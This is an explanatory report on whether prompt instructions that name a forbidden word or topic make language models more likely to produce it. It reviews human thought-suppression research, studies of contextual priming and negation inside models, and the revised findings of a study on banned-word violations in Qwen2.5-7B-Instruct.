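# Negative instructions that prime the forbidden concept in language models

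## Why telling a model not to say something might make it say it

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People instruct these models mainly in plain language, and many of the instructions are prohibitions. For example, a shop may tell its assistant not to mention a rival, or a reader may ask for a plot summary without the ending. An instruction that forbids something has to name it, which puts the name in the text the model uses to predict its answer. Several groups of researchers suspect that this makes the model more likely to mention the forbidden thing. In this report, the forbidden concept, or X, is the word, entity or topic that the model should leave out, and a named ban is an instruction that names X and forbids it, such as "do not mention X".

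Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, named this the Pink Elephant Problem and illustrated it with a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities. In the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, the operator tells the chatbot not to bring up American universities and to say something about British ones instead. In the failed exchange, the chatbot says Stanford is an amazing school and asks which undergraduate programmes there interest the user. In the successful one, it apologises that it cannot answer questions about American universities and offers help with British ones.

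The example is a sketch, and it leaves the cause of the failure open. The apology in the successful version makes sense only if the user had asked about American universities, and a chatbot with no ban at all would then probably have talked about Stanford too. Whether the ban did any harm depends on a comparison with the base rate, meaning how often the model produces X when the prompt contains no instruction about it. A ban can lower that rate and still fail on a particular occasion. (Even the successful reply, read strictly, contains the words "American universities".)

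### White bears

Folk psychology holds that people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one. A laboratory study, *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), used a white bear instead. The researchers asked 34 students, one at a time, to speak their thoughts aloud into a tape recorder. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they did, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in reverse order.

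While suppressing the thought, the students rang the bell or mentioned the bear 6.78 times on average, or more than once a minute. They did so 19.22 times while trying to think of it, so suppression partly worked. The experiment became famous because students who had first suppressed the bear then rang or mentioned it about 22 times in the thinking period, compared with about 16 times for students who had started with that task. Psychologists call this later surge the rebound.

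A follow-up with 49 usable recordings added a group told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This did not reliably prevent thoughts of the bear during suppression, but afterwards the group reported thinking of the bear 21 times on average, compared with 34 for students who had suppressed the thought without a substitute.

Neither experiment had a group with no instruction about bears, so neither measured how often students would have thought of a white bear anyway. That rate was presumably close to zero, since few people think of white bears unprompted. In that sense the instruction did make the students think of one, but any other sentence about a white bear might have done the same.

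Wegner's later explanation, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), rests on two mental processes. An operating process makes an effort to fill the mind with other things. A monitoring process checks whether that effort is still necessary by searching for the banned thought. This search takes little effort and runs without attention. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, describes it as an active search that primes what it looks for. As long as people can concentrate, the operating process keeps the thought away. A second task or a deadline weakens that process, but the monitoring continues. In word-association tests under time pressure, people who were suppressing a word blurted it out more often than people told to concentrate on it. Wegner adds that such effects are often small and that experimenters frequently need artificial mental loads to produce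 them.

One line of this research measured speech, which is closer to what a chatbot produces. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) had speakers describe an object, such as a triangle, that a listener could also see. Only the speaker could see a second, larger triangle, so saying "small triangle" gave away that it existed. Speakers told to conceal the hidden object leaked it this way more often than speakers who weren't.

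Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies and measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation. During suppression, with no second task, people who tried to avoid a thought had it far less often than people who tried to concentrate on it (d = −1.38). Under mental load, such as holding a string of digits in memory, they had it more often (d = +0.34), as Wegner had predicted, though only a handful of studies imposed a load. The rebound after suppression was small (d = +0.19), and it was indistinguishable from zero after one correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

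Wang and colleagues compared suppression with deliberate concentration, not with free thought, so their comparison doesn't address whether adding a ban to a prompt works better or worse than leaving it out. A more recent review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025), reports that the effect ran the other way in 46 percent of the rebound comparisons in the 2020 data, and concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects in healthy people. Niczyporuk contrasts these comparisons with experiments in which people learn pairs of words and then, on seeing the first word of a pair, refuse to think of the second. They later remember the refused words worse than words from pairs that the experimenter had left alone. In clinical work, *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* likewise reports no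 evidence of rebound after people practised suppressing distressing thoughts.

The human evidence supports the fairly modest claim that bans on thoughts mostly work while people attend to them, but can make the banned thoughts more likely under cognitive load.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They reason that a model has to activate an internal representation of X to follow "do not mention X", and that this activation may make the word more likely. That is plausible, but Wegner's theory relies on a monitoring process that keeps searching for the banned thought and an effortful process that tires and leaves the monitor unchecked, and nobody has identified either in a language model. Mann and colleagues also use "load" to mean extra text between the ban and the answer, which differs from the mental effort of a person keeping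 digits in mind. They also point to a component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that lowers the probability of certain words. If naming X raises its probability in a language model, the explanation has to come from how such models work, and the size of the increase has to be measured in them.

### The parts of a language model

Before a model processes any text, a separate piece of software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. "Bear" may be one token and a rare surname four. For every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one in accordance with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If X consists of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the probability that X comes next after a context c is a product:

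p(X | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The chance that X appears somewhere in a long answer is usually much higher than its chance at any one position. If X had a 0.1 percent chance at each of 300 positions, about 26 percent of answers would contain it at least once.

The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one per token. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

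pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so that a token with a probability of 1 percent rises to about 2.7 percent. Subtracting 1 divides the odds by the same factor.

A language model processes incoming tokens through a stack of layers to produce logits. Small models have about a dozen layers, and large ones can have a hundred or more. At each token position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents little more than the token at that position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its numbers are activations, the general term for the values inside a network while it runs. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream at the latest position into logits.

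Most layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. Each of its units, called attention heads, assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over information from those with high weights. This lets a prohibition at the top of a prompt, including the forbidden name itself, affect a word that the model writes a thousand tokens later. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and transforms the information attention has brought there. Researchers often describe it as a store of associations from training, such as the one between Stanford and American universities. Such associations are one way a ban on mentioning American universities might make the model more likely to mention Stanford.

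A further idea concerns what the residual stream represents. One can picture its value at a given position as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For many concepts, researchers have found a direction in that space along which the point shifts when the concept is present. A simple recipe for finding such a concept direction is to average the activations over texts that concern X and subtract the average over texts that do not:

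v = mean(h | texts about X) − mean(h | other texts)

For a new text with activations h at a chosen layer, h·v / |v| (the length of h along the direction v) estimates how strongly X is present. The estimate works better for some concepts than for others. It may also fail to distinguish a text that recommends Stanford from one that forbids mentioning it, since both concern Stanford.

All these parts get their settings from training, which has at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of existing text. Such text tends to stay on its subject, so a page that mentions American universities once will probably mention them again, and a model that predicts well has to reflect this. In instruction tuning, which comes afterwards, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, until "do not mention" works as an order instead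 of as one more phrase to continue. A ban that names X therefore plausibly has two opposing effects, because the patterns of ordinary text make the model more likely to mention X and instruction tuning makes it less likely. This explanation does not require a monitoring process.

### The argument

From this one can build a case against named bans in five steps.

1. A named ban puts X into the context, the text that the model processes before it answers.
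2. The presence of X in the context raises the probability that the model says X.
3. This rise can outweigh the ban, so that X becomes more probable than it would be with no instruction.
4. Some methods suppress X without naming it in the context.
5. These methods suppress X at least as well as a named ban does, and at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, anyone who wants a model to leave X out should avoid the name.

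The first premise is true by definition. The second describes priming and the third describes backfire, and a model can show priming without backfire. Suppose that naming X in the instruction adds 1 to its logit and the words "do not mention" subtract 3. The net change is -2, so a token with a probability of 1 percent falls to about 0.14 percent, even though naming X made it more likely. If the words subtract only 0.5, the probability rises to about 1.6 percent, and the operator would have done better to leave the instruction out. Real influences on a logit do not separate so neatly, but the example shows why evidence of priming is not evidence of backfire.

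The third premise also contains the word "can", so one clear case would make it true. But that would be a poor reason to change how people write prompts. Operators need to know how often bans backfire, in which models, and with what kinds of X.

The methods in the fourth premise either use a concept direction to alter the model's activations while it runs or train the model beforehand to prefer answers without X. Both keep the name of X out of the context, but someone still has to specify X earlier, when collecting the texts that define the direction or the pairs of answers for training. This earlier step is not a drawback if the name primes the model only when the model processes it just before answering.

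The fifth premise matters most in practice. If the alternatives suppress X better and have few drawbacks, an operator has reason to use them even if bans never backfire. If they make the rest of the answer worse, or require access to model internals that most operators do not have, a ban that occasionally backfires may still be the best tool available, because it takes only one sentence and anyone who can write a prompt can use it.

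## Priming, backfire and failed suppression told apart

A ban that often fails may still help. If a model says X in 90 of 100 answers without an instruction and in 40 of 100 with a ban, the ban has kept X out of about 50 answers, although anyone who reads only the 40 failures will think it useless or worse. Telling such a case from backfire takes measurements of the same prompt under different conditions:

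- P₀ is the base rate, with no instruction about X.
- Pₘ is the probability that the model says X when the prompt mentions it without forbidding it.
- P₁ is the probability when the prompt contains the named ban.

Priming means that Pₘ is higher than P₀, and backfire means that P₁ is higher than P₀. In failed suppression, P₁ is no higher than P₀, but the model still says X.

Probabilities are awkward to compare directly, because there is much more room for a rise from 1 percent than from 99 percent. Log-odds avoid this problem. They are defined as L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and adding 1 to a token's logit while the other logits stay the same adds exactly 1 to its log-odds. On this scale the net change is a sum:

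L(P₁) − L(P₀) = [L(Pₘ) − L(P₀)] + [L(P₁) − L(Pₘ)]

The first bracket is the mention effect and the second is the ban effect. Here is an invented example with two bans of different strength:

| Condition | Probability of X | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Mention without a ban | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Weak named ban | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| Strong named ban | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The mention adds 1.35 to the log-odds and the weak ban subtracts 0.89, leaving a net rise of 0.46. The ban halves the probability that the bare mention produced, but it still backfires because the concept remains more likely than it would be if the prompt omitted it. An experimenter would therefore recommend "do not mention X" after comparing it with "mention X", but advise against it after comparing it with a prompt that omits X.

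The strong ban subtracts 2.10, for a net fall of 0.75. Priming is just as large here, but you can't see it by comparing P₀ with P₁. It would still make the ban less effective. A method that delivered the same −2.10 without naming the concept would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent instead of 5.

The split between the two effects depends on how the experimenter words the mention. "Include X" is a request for the word, and "X?" can be read as a suggested answer, so either may give a larger mention effect than a passing reference would. The wording of the mention doesn't affect the net change. If we assume that the words of prohibition never make X more likely than a bare mention does, backfire always indicates priming, but the absence of backfire doesn't show whether priming occurred.

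### Mentions without a ban

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran an early test of how mentioning a word affects BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a hidden word in a sentence. They took statements that the larger version of BERT completed correctly and added a wrong word and a question mark before each one, which they called a misprime. Given "Birds can …", BERT ranked "fly" first and "talk" third, with a log-probability of −2.8 for "talk". Given "Talk? Birds can …", it ranked "talk" first, at −0.2. If these are natural logarithms, the probability of "talk" rose from about 6 to 82 percent, a mention effect of roughly +4.2.

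The effect depended heavily on the added word. In the largest group, 7,034 facts, adding random words ("Dinosaurs? Munich is located in …") reduced BERT's correct answers by 22.1 percent. Words that correctly answered another question of the same type, such as "Somalia", reduced them by 48.3 percent. The largest drop, 59.9 percent, came from wrong answers that BERT had ranked highly, such as "Prussia". Even with twenty neutral sentences between such a misprime and the question, the drop was 41.2 percent.

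These percentages are slightly inflated as a measure of priming. Kassner and Schütze started from questions that BERT had answered correctly, so its score could only fall, and a new wrong answer wasn't necessarily the named word. BERT also had no training in following instructions. But the probes separate the effect of mentioning a word from the effect of prohibiting it, because a misprime contains no prohibition.

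More recent models show the same tendency. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested GPT-2 XL and four models from Meta's Llama series with questions of fact. Before some questions they placed a true statement about something else, and before others a single random word, such as "Promotion". Words from this added text typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 without it, and their probabilities could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. At such low probabilities, this is a mention effect of +2.3 to +4.6. The researchers call the tendency contextual entrainment. The results for random words are particularly telling, because a random word gives the model no hint about the answer. (Even so, a hundredfold rise from 0.00001 only reaches one in a thousand, so strong priming can be of no practical importance.)

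Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences and 26 models. They measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rose when the prompt already contained that sentence. Across base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, the average rise was 2.02. Switching off 2 to 4 percent of the attention heads reduced it to 1.11 and lowered accuracy on questions without added context by 2.3 percentage points. Switching off the same number of random heads barely changed the rise, so specific attention heads cause a good share of the mention effect.

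It is less clear how much instruction tuning weakens priming. In Liu and Chu's comparison, the rise was 2.42 in the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B and 2.32 in the tuned version. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with repetition raising a word's log-probability by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruction-tuned ones. Both studies still found the effect after tuning, and their figures need not conflict because they used different materials.

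Larger models are susceptible too. Liu and Chu found that entrainment mostly shrank with size, for example from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested to 3.35 in the largest. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found opposite trends for different kinds of context in two older model families. The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens.

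The second premise of the case against named bans, that mentioning X raises its probability, is therefore well supported. The +1.35 in the worked example is also within the range that *Automatic or Controlled?* reports for instruction-tuned models. But none of these experiments includes a ban, so they don't show how often the effect of mentioning X outweighs the effect of banning it.

### Semantic pressure

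Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured P₀ and P₁ in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. The 2,500 prompts each call for a one-word answer. Some are idioms ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the …"), some ask for facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, and others draw on common sense or are more open-ended. The named ban took the form "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

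Rana calls P₀ the semantic pressure towards X. It is the probability that the model gives X as its answer before anyone adds a ban. Because a model can write the same word in several ways, Rana added up the probabilities of its variants:

P₀ = Σᵥ p(v | prompt without a ban)

Here v runs over forms such as "Paris", "PARIS" and "Paris.", with and without a space in front.

Pressure turned out to predict violations. Under the ban, the model said the forbidden word in 5 percent of answers at low pressure and 44 percent at high pressure. Rana summarised the relationship with a logistic curve:

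p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.53 to 3.01. Worked through at three levels of pressure, the curve gives the following values:

| Pressure P₀ | −2.95 + 2.76·P₀ | Violations under the ban | Net change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6.5% | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17.2% | −1.57 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 38.6% | −2.66 |

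Bans fail most often against the most natural answers (third column), but they also prevent a larger share of those answers (last column). At a pressure of 0.9, the ban prevents more than half of the answers that would have contained X, compared with only about a third at 0.1. On average, this is failed suppression, in which high-pressure words get through often because the model was already so likely to say them.

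The formula predicts violations in at least 5 percent of answers for any word, including one that the model would never say. At the left end of the curve, this minimum puts the predicted rate above P₀. For a word with a pressure of 1 percent, the formula predicts violations in 5.1 percent of answers, and the predicted rate stays above P₀ up to a pressure of about 6 percent. The curve is therefore not evidence of backfire at low pressure, and finding backfire requires comparing P₀ with P₁ prompt by prompt.

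### Backfire among failures and successes

Rana made this comparison for all 2,500 prompts, counting 624 as failures and 1,876 as successes. P₁ was higher than P₀ in 27.2 percent of the failures (about 170 prompts) and 12.8 percent of the successes (about 240). By this measure, the ban backfired in about 410 prompts, or roughly one in six.

In the other 454 or so failures, the ban lowered the probability of X or left it unchanged, and the model produced X anyway. Nearly three quarters of the failures were therefore failed suppression. The 240 successes show that a ban can also backfire without anyone noticing. If naming a word raises its probability from 0.1 to 1 percent, the model will still leave it out almost every time.

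A prompt counts towards the 410 however small the rise in probability, which inflates the figure. Language models usually run with rounded numbers to save memory, and rounding alone can push a tiny probability up or down. Adding any sentence also shifts the probabilities somewhat. Comparing each ban with a ban on an unrelated word would better show how many of the rises come from naming the forbidden word.

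Comparing failures with successes has a subtler problem. A prompt counts as a failure if the model says X under the ban, and P₁ is the probability that it does, so sorting prompts by outcome largely sorts them by P₁. Among prompts of similar pressure, Rana found that the ban lowered the probability of X by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65). Sorting by P₁ would produce such a gap whatever the reason bans fail, because if two prompts start from the same P₀ and only one ends with a high P₁, the ban must have lowered the probability less for that one. The difference between 27.2 and 12.8 percent partly reflects the same selection.

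Rana reports that in the failures at low pressure, the ban raised the probability of X. The way the prompts were sorted makes this almost inevitable, since a word that starts near zero cannot become a likely answer without a rise. But these prompts are still clear cases of backfire, because the model would rarely have said the word and became likely to say it once told not to. So the third premise, that the rise from a mention can outweigh the ban, is true of at least some prompts in this model.

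### The missing base rate in version 1

The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* attributed 441 of 504 failures, or 87.5 percent, to priming. It attributed the other 63 to what Rana called override, in which the ban suppressed the word but other parts of the model outweighed that suppression. Rana concluded that naming the forbidden word was the main risk factor and advised people to avoid naming it, for instance by banning all cities instead of Paris. The revised version supersedes these figures.

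Version 1 classed a failure as priming if either the ban had raised the probability of the forbidden word or the model gave more attention to that word than to the words of prohibition. In Rana's example, the prompt asks for the end of the idiom "By the …" and bans "book". The model's attention to "book" was 0.30, against 0.11 for the prohibition, and it answered "book".

Version 1 lacked the same measurement for the successes, which the revised version adds. The model attended more to the forbidden word in 90 percent of failures and in 93 percent of successes. The pattern is therefore close to universal and cannot explain why some bans fail. If anything, failures were slightly less common with the pattern. By these percentages, about 24 percent of the prompts with it were failures, compared with just under a third of the prompts without it. A model presumably needs to attend to the forbidden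 word to know what to avoid.

Meeting either criterion was enough to classify a failure as priming, and nearly every failure qualified because of the attention pattern. Under the probability criterion alone, the share falls from 87.5 to 27.2 percent. The lower figure still includes cases of backfire, which are indirect evidence of priming. Rana now concludes that naming a word can prime the model to say it, but that most failures are better described as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers.

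(One of version 1's examples should have raised doubts by itself. For a prompt about the currency of Brazil, it reports that the ban lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92 and left it at 0.82. The word would have had to start with a probability of 1.74.)

### The last layers

Rana also looked for where in the model failures and successes diverge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into logits after an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Repeating this at every layer shows how the probability of X changes from layer to layer. The conversion works best on the last layers, since the model never uses it on the earlier ones.

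A related technique, direct logit attribution, estimates how much the output of each attention or feed-forward component raises or lowers the logit of X.

In the revised results, both techniques place the divergence in layers 22 to 27. The feed-forward parts there push towards X, and the attention parts push against it. In failures, the feed-forward push is stronger and the attention push is weaker. This fits the common view that feed-forward parts store associations, and so would push towards "bush" after "two in the" whatever the instructions, while attention brings in the ban from earlier in the prompt.

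Version 1 reported that attention in layer 27 pushed against X more strongly in failures (−0.132) than in successes (−0.048), but was overwhelmed by a larger feed-forward push toward X (+0.386, compared with +0.097 in successes). The revised version reverses the attention finding, so failures combine a stronger feed-forward push with weaker resistance from attention. This affects the search for a remedy, because version 1 implied that only the feed-forward push needed weakening.

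Both techniques describe where the probability of X comes from, and sorting prompts by outcome affects their results too. A failure is a prompt in which X ended up likely, so the contributions to X's logit tend to have a higher total in failures than in successes. Attribution can locate the contributions that differ between the two groups, but it doesn't establish why they differ.

Activation patching is a more direct test of cause. The researcher runs the model with and without the ban and copies the activations at one layer from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied activations affect it. In version 1, Rana copied activations from the run without a ban into the run with one, for 769 high-pressure prompts. Copying at most of the layers up to layer 22 lowered the probability of X by about 0.10 to 0.22. The effect was close to zero at layer 23, and copying at layers 24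 to 27 raised the probability by up to 0.07. Rana took this as proof that the last layers drive the failures.

That conclusion did not follow. Activations from a run without a ban contain no trace of the ban, so inserting them late in the model erases much of the ban's effect up to that point and should make X more likely, whether or not those layers cause failures. The revised version makes the more careful claim that the late layers carry the instruction's effect in both directions. This is causal evidence about where the ban acts in this model, but it does not explain why the ban acts weakly on some prompts or how the model represents the "not".

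### Longer answers and other models

The study tested one fairly small model on one-word answers, and its internal analysis covers only the first token of each word. It had no condition that mentions X without banning it, so Rana could measure the net change but not the separate effects of the mention and the ban. In the roughly 2,090 prompts without backfire, priming may have been absent, or a stronger effect from the ban may have hidden it, as in the worked example.

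The one-in-six figure also depends on the mix of prompts. In version 1's count, 1,193 prompts had a pressure below 0.2, 916 had a pressure of at least 0.8, and 391 fell in between. High-pressure prompts offer little opportunity for backfire, because a word's probability can hardly rise further once it is at 99 percent. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) starts from a similar expectation that one related word should matter more when the rest of the sentence barely constrains the answer. When an operator bans a topic that rarely comes up, pressure is low, so the ban has little to prevent and even a small priming effect from mentioning the topic may outweigh the ban's benefit.

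The experiment in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) comes closest to all three conditions. Ramnauth and Scassellati gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", alone or with one added sentence, and checked whether the answer named a particular concept. The model named it in 10.0 percent of answers to the plain request and 48.3 percent when the prompt said to include it. When the prompt banned the concept by name, the reported rate was zero.

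The ban's apparent complete success needs qualifying in both comparisons. "Include white bear in the description" requests the concept, so the 48.3 percent combines obedience with any effect of the mention. Ramnauth and Scassellati also removed answers that named the concept from their analysis of the ban, which guarantees a rate of zero. Their table lists 375 answers under the ban and 408 under the plain request. If all 33 missing answers were violations, the ban failed in about 8 percent of cases, hardly better than no instruction. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8 percent, and even the highest rate would not amount to backfire on average.

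They also looked for subtler traces by scoring how close each answer was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Answers under the ban averaged 0.284 and answers to the plain request 0.275, a small but statistically significant difference. However, answers under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, averaged 0.299. The concept's name alone cannot explain the shift towards it, because the unrelated ban did not contain that name.

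In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words. The game's makers choose words that come to mind easily, so the pressure to use them is high. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models write descriptions of up to 30 words for 194 Italian cards. Google's gemma-3-4b-it followed the rules on 34.0 percent of the cards when the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, and on 91.2 percent when the prompt listed and banned them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, went from 24.7 to 72.2 percent.

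These bans name several forbidden words at once, so priming has many chances to occur, yet they greatly reduce violations. gpt-oss-20b still breaks the rules on more than a quarter of the cards, which on average is failed suppression. The averages could hide backfire on individual words, particularly words a model would seldom have used without the ban. Candussio and colleagues scored whole descriptions, so if a ban removes four obvious words and prompts one unlikely one, the card counts as a violation with or without the ban.

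## How a model represents "not X"

A model may not process a named ban in two steps, although splitting the ban into a mention effect and a ban effect suggests that the name first makes X more likely and the words "do not" then make it less likely. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two possibilities, suppression and construction.

Suppose a model has to complete "A substance that is not a gas at room temperature is …". Under suppression, the model makes substances in general more likely, including both oxygen and iron, and then makes the gases less likely. Under construction, it combines "not" and "gas" into a single representation that means roughly "solid or liquid", which directly makes iron more likely without having to suppress oxygen.

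The two accounts differ on priming. If a model relies on suppression, the concept becomes active and the outcome depends on how strongly the model then suppresses it, so a weakly suppressed concept can backfire. If a model relies on construction, it uses the name mostly to build a representation of something else, so priming should be small unless other parts of the model react to the name by itself.

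Construction should also work best when the negated phrase has a natural opposite. For example, "not a gas" suggests a solid or a liquid, but "not Stanford" could mean almost anything. So a model that handles "not a gas" by construction may still need suppression to obey "do not mention Stanford".

### Sentences with a natural opposite

Zhou and colleagues phrased each of 162 questions four ways, giving 648 pairs of prompts. A typical pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a …" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …", with "frog" and "dog" as the correct answers. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. They counted how often the correct answer had a higher logit than the other one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

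| Model | "Indeed" | "Not" | "Not", with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |

The models did poorly on the negated prompts, but in 95 to 98 percent of pairs the "not" shifted the balance between the two answers towards the correct one. The shift was often too weak. Both prompts in a pair mention amphibians, so the comparison has no base rate from a prompt that doesn't mention them and can't show whether the negation backfired.

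Zhou and colleagues studied how "not" takes effect inside Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained a simple classifier to detect, from the activations at the word "amphibian", whether the sentence contained "not". By layer 4 the classifier was nearly always right, which suggests that early attention carries the negation to the word it applies to.

They then ran two causal tests at the position where the model produces its answer. In one, they copied the output of some attention layers from the "indeed" prompt into the "not" prompt and checked whether the model's preference flipped to the wrong answer. In the other, they switched off attention in a few neighbouring layers by letting the position attend only to itself and the first token, a marker that carries no information about the sentence. Both tests pointed to the middle layers. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when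 they switched off attention around layer 14 of 32.

Applying the logit lens to the output of these layers gives some idea of what they contribute. When the prompt contained "not" and "gas", the output favoured "solid". It favoured "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues used another language model to label the most and least favoured tokens in each of nine layers. At least one of the ten most favoured tokens fitted the negated phrase in more than 80 percent of examples. The least favoured tokens included words related to the concept being negated in only a little over 30 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is the more prominent.

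The examples are strong evidence that construction happens, but the ranking of the two mechanisms is less certain. Ten tokens in each of nine layers give 90 chances to find a suitable word, and the labelling model's instructions were fairly generous, since their worked example accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". The counts also don't measure how much either mechanism changes the answer. A model could produce a recognisable "solid" in most examples and still succeed mainly because it lowers "oxygen".

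The last column of the table concerns the failures. When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in every layer from a chosen one onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. They attribute this to a shortcut in some attention heads in the later layers, which respond to "amphibian" by promoting "frog" regardless of the rest of the sentence, and so partly reverse the effect of the middle layers. In published training checkpoints of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped early in pretraining and then recovered, as one would expect if the shortcut formed first.

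The gains are somewhat overstated because the best layer for each model was chosen on the same prompts used to measure them. Even then, no model reached 70 percent. But the intervention removes only information that attention would have added late in the model, so the improvement is good evidence that some of this information was harmful.

The shortcut resembles priming, except that it promotes a word associated with the name instead of the name itself. That matters for bans on topics, since an operator who forbids American universities wants to keep out Stanford too. In Rana's experiments on forbidden words, however, attention in the last layers pushed against the forbidden word. Rana used an instruction-tuned model and explicit bans, either of which could explain the different result.

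### Questions with one correct answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer. They built 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions from six existing benchmarks, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" as the negating words. Some questions test factual knowledge, some require reasoning over a supplied text, and others are about images.

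They tested eight models and looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. Averaged across the benchmarks, the rate at which models repeated the same answer to the negated question ranged from 37 percent for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 71 percent for Llama 3.1-8B. Among recent commercial models, the rate was about 40 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city.

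These figures can't show backfire because Yoon and colleagues selected cases in which the model had already given the answer, so its frequency could only fall. Naming the answer can't have caused the repetition either, because "Madrid" doesn't appear in the question. Semantic pressure is a better explanation, and the models did repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally. Some repetitions may be sensible, since hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and "Madrid" is a helpful reply if the "not" was a mistake. An explicit ban is harder to interpret as a mistake.

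Yoon and colleagues then examined how negation changes an answer when it succeeds, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. At the last position of the prompt, negation shifted the residual stream in much the same direction for different questions. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where 1 indicates an identical direction. Subtracting this mean shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases, but worked less well in the Llama and Qwen models.

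Three changes follow in the later layers:

- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain" and so contribute less support for "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps cities likely in general.
- Certain neurons in the feed-forward parts favour a particular replacement, such as "Paris".

To test whether these changes affected the answer, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values on the plain question. This moved the balance between the old and new answers 35 percent of the way back, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen components.

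Yoon and colleagues argue that models weaken the original answer and promote a favourite, without using the original answer to decide what to exclude. A person might instead recall Madrid and then pick some other city. The best evidence for their account is that the neurons promote similar candidates within a category even when the original answers differ. Promoting Paris therefore gives a correct answer when the question is about Spain but a wrong one when it is about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common reply to negated questions of that type.

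The evidence about the suppression itself is more mixed, because it was weaker in the failures but strengthening it prevented few of them. The head that Yoon and colleagues use as their main example reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 38.1 to 17.2 percent in failures, and from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in successes. When the researchers removed everything that five such heads took from those words, the model still repeated its original answer in 94.9 percent of the cases where it had done so before. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons reduced this to 58.6 percent.

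Those neurons also suppress the original answer. In the successful cases, doubling their changes lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the replacement by 1.06, so the replacement gained only relative to the original. Overall, the correction is too weak in many failures, and strengthening it helps, but weak suppression by the attention heads explains few of these failures.

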